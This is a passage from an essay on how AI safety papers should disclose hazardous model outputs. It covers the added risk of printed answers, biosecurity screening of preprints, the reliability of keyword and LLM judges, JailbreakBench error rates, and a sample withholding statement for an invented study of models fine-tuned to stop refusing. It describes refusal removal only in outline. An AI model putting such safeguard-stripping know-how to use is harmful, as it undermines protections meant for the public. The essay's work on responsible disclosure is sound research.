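Researchers who are unsure how dangerous an answer is have a reason to withhold it, because they can still release it later but can't take it back once it's published. However, policymakers may then act on a result before anyone has been able to check it, and a team that waits until it is certain may never release the answer.

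The details that make a text dangerous usually have little scientific value. A study of safeguards might need to show that a model gave the correct oven temperature, but its argument would be the same whether that temperature was 200 or 220 °C. Readers who want to check the claim do need the figure, but they are a small minority, and researchers can give them access separately.

The argument about capable attackers also leaves out less skilled people, who may get more from a selected and verified answer than from the model itself. Gopal and colleagues add that people may be more likely to attempt something that looks easy. If so, a convincing transcript could do harm even when its content is already in libraries.

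Both sides could accept a paper that explains its method, reports all its results and omits the working instructions. The remaining disagreements are largely factual. They concern how much a printed answer adds, how much of it is already public, and whether scores can replace the missing text.

### What a printed answer adds

When the weights and the method are public, the relevant quantity is the extra help that the text gives to someone who already has both:

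added risk = P(success with model, method and text) − P(success with model and method)

In the harmless example of mending punctures, with invented numbers, a skilled user who can remove the model's refusals might succeed 60% of the time without the printed answer and 61% with it. Someone who struggles to run the model at all might go from 10% to 25%. People who favour openness tend to have the skilled user in mind, while those who favour withholding tend to worry about the unskilled one, who gains much more from the printed answer.

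The best available evidence suggests that text is often not what novices lack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the 2026 laboratory trial mentioned at the start, which had the kind of control group that the hackathon lacked. The trial gave 153 novices five biology tasks, and let one group use a language model and the other use the internet without AI. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource. The model helped little, and a printed page would probably help less because it cannot answer follow-up questions.

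That result supports openness, but it applies to beginners and to models from mid-2025. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. Someone with good laboratory skills who lacks one piece of information might gain a lot from a single verified detail. None of these studies compared readers of full transcripts with readers of redacted ones, so nobody has directly measured what redaction prevents.

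Secrecy also makes the added risk harder to estimate. Transformer reports that Anthropic has said it has a limited understanding of who might carry out an attack and what abilities they would need, partly because access to information is restricted. Researchers who withhold text to reduce a risk may therefore be guessing at its size, because governments have not shared the relevant information with them.

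### Sensitive material in open preprints

If the same information is already freely available, redacting a model's answer protects little. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for sensitive biology on bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 for terms such as the names of dangerous pathogens, and found 2,361 matches. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the 1,000 most recent matches three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria.

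GPT-4.1 gave 232 of the 1,000 papers an average of at least 3 on one or more criteria. A keyword search had selected these papers, so that proportion doesn't apply to biology preprints in general. If the other 1,361 papers it found were similar and it missed nothing, about 550 of the 52,713 papers in the full collection would qualify, or 1%. Only 53 of the 1,000 reached the threshold on the five criteria closest to usable instructions, such as exact quantities and production methods. Under the same assumptions, that would be about 0.2% of the collection.

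Even these figures are uncertain. GPT-4.1 gave the screened papers an average score of 1.16, while OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the same papers 0.19. Sharma and colleagues also checked how consistently GPT-4.1 scored each paper across the three runs. By their count, eight of the 17 criteria met the minimum for exploratory work, and none met the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Scores were least consistent on the criterion that matters most for this question, which covers ways to make or acquire a dangerous agent. Several criteria have names in the reliability results that don't match the definitions in the paper's appendix, so it is hard to be sure what some of the figures measure.

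The method can tell sensitive subjects from ordinary ones, because random papers from outside the screened group scored close to zero. But the researchers read only the abstracts, which state a paper's subject and findings, and instructions are normally in the methods section. Sharma and colleagues say they measured the availability of information, not anyone's ability to use it.

The study shows that open preprints discuss sensitive topics so often that a paper gains little by hiding the name of a well-known pathogen. It isn't evidence that a particular procedure is public, so it can't justify printing one.

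Sharma and colleagues faced the disclosure problem themselves when they released their prompts, scoring rules and annotated dataset so that others could check the work. A list of papers ranked by how sensitive they look is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, though a fairly weak one when the ranking is this unreliable.

### Whether scores can replace text

A score can stand in for withheld text only if readers have reason to trust the scoring. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a common method that scores answers by their technical keywords. They took good answers to hazardous chemistry questions, had a language model add realistic mistakes, and checked whether the scores fell. The keyword method caught only 10.5% of the mistakes, so an answer could keep a high score after an error had made it useless.

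A second method, in which a language model compared each answer with reference answers, caught 50.9%. When choosing the better of two answers, it agreed with human experts 88% of the time. The keyword method agreed with them 75% of the time, hardly better than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer. If a paper reports only keyword scores and withholds the answers, readers can't discover that the scores mostly measure something else.

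Measuring refusals is easier, but the choice of judge still matters. *JailbreakBench* compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three human experts on 300 examples. A rule-based judge wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless responses and missed 9.1% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe text, wrongly flagged 9.0% and missed 60.9%. Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt wrongly flagged 11.6% and missed 5.5%.

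If half the answers in a new study are harmful and these error rates stay the same, the fixed rules would label 78% of all the answers harmful, Llama-3-70B 53% and Llama Guard 24%. A reader can work backwards from any of these attack success rates to an estimate of 50%, but only if they know the error rates.

Researchers can often use harmless text to show whether a scoring method works. Kaunismaa and colleagues applied both of their methods to a journal's expert-checked procedures for making ordinary chemicals. The keyword method found about 40% of its keywords in these procedures, the same as in answers from a weaker model, compared with 82% in answers from a stronger one. It therefore rated correct, published chemistry no higher than the weaker model's answers. Anyone can repeat a test like this because it requires no hazardous material.

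If scores have been validated in this way, authors can report them instead of the model's outputs to show that it complied. Scores are weaker evidence that an answer was correct, because a scoring method that works on ordinary chemistry may fail on a hazardous subject. To show correctness, authors should also report specialists' judgements and let an outsider check a sample of the answers.

### When disclosure depends on the result

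Researchers can print all the outputs when a safeguard holds, because they are refusals, but print less or nothing when it fails, because the outputs may be dangerous. Each decision may be sensible, but together they can mislead anyone who reads the literature as a whole.

Suppose 40 teams each study a safeguard, and half find that it holds. Those 20 teams all publish, but only eight of the 20 whose safeguards fail do, because the other 12 decide their results are too sensitive. A reader would find 28 papers, with safeguards holding in 20 of them, or 71%, when the true figure is 50%. A reader who knew that only 40% of failures are published could divide the eight published failures by 0.4 to get the correct total of 20. The opposite bias is also possible, because researchers who develop attacks may prefer to write about the ones that succeed.

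Publishing every result but giving less detail about failures causes a different problem. Readers of the hackathon paper can confirm that Base refused by reading its refusals, but they can't check whether Spicy's answers were any good. Across many papers, outsiders would correct mistakes in reports of success but not in reports of failure. A company could also call an embarrassing result hazardous, and readers couldn't tell whether it was.

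Withholding only the bad results can reveal them. If a laboratory names the model in nine reports and leaves the name out of the tenth, readers will suspect that the tenth model failed badly, and may guess which one it was. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers carry this risk because what a team makes public can depend on the result.

A team can avoid much of this by deciding which kinds of text to release before it has any results. For example, it could withhold all long answers on the hazardous subject, including the harmless failures, and publish the same table of counts whatever the results. Posting a dated plan before the experiment also helps, because other people will notice if no paper follows. Sometimes a result will be dangerous enough to justify breaking the plan. The team should then report that it did so or, if even that would reveal too much, have someone outside the project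 keep a record of the change.

### A model withholding statement

Readers should be able to tell from a withholding statement how much is missing, which of the paper's claims depend on the missing material, whom they are trusting, and what withholding can't achieve. The following example, with invented figures and dates, is for the invented bicycle study, in which complete repair instructions stand in for hazardous text.

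> We generated 4,800 outputs from five states of the model. We publish all 240 prompts, the 3,741 outputs in our open class (scooter answers, refusals, and empty or incoherent text) and one of the 590 general answers about bicycles. We withhold the other 1,058 outputs: 589 general answers, 298 answers that are partial or widely available, and 171 that describe a complete repair, alone or in combination. We also withhold the fine-tuning data and the three tampered models. Our table of results counts every output, including those we withhold. The original model is public, and anyone who can fine-tune it could produce similar answers. Withholding ours will not stop them, but it denies tested repairs to people who could not produce them or tell which ones work. The general answers are probably harmless one at a time, but together with the prompts they could help someone train another model to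 stop refusing. Readers can confirm that the outputs we call refusals are refusals, and can regrade the scooter answers, but they cannot confirm that the bicycle repairs are correct. For that they must rely on two mechanics, who graded each withheld answer separately, and a third, who settled their 40 disagreements. An outside mechanic drew 60 of the 171 complete repairs at random, compared them with our published descriptions and found no errors. With 95% confidence, we have misdescribed at most six of the 171. The university paid her, and we could not change her report. We set our release rules before the first run, and they did not depend on whether the refusals held. After seeing the results, we made one change and withheld all but one of the general answers, which we had planned to publish in full. Researchers can apply to the university's research-data office to see the withheld outputs.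 Two people outside the project, one of them a mechanic, decide within a month. The office will keep the outputs until 30 November 2027 and will then delete them or announce a one-year extension. We posted a salted checksum for each of the 4,800 outputs before the outside mechanic drew her sample, so that anyone with access can confirm that the files have not changed since.
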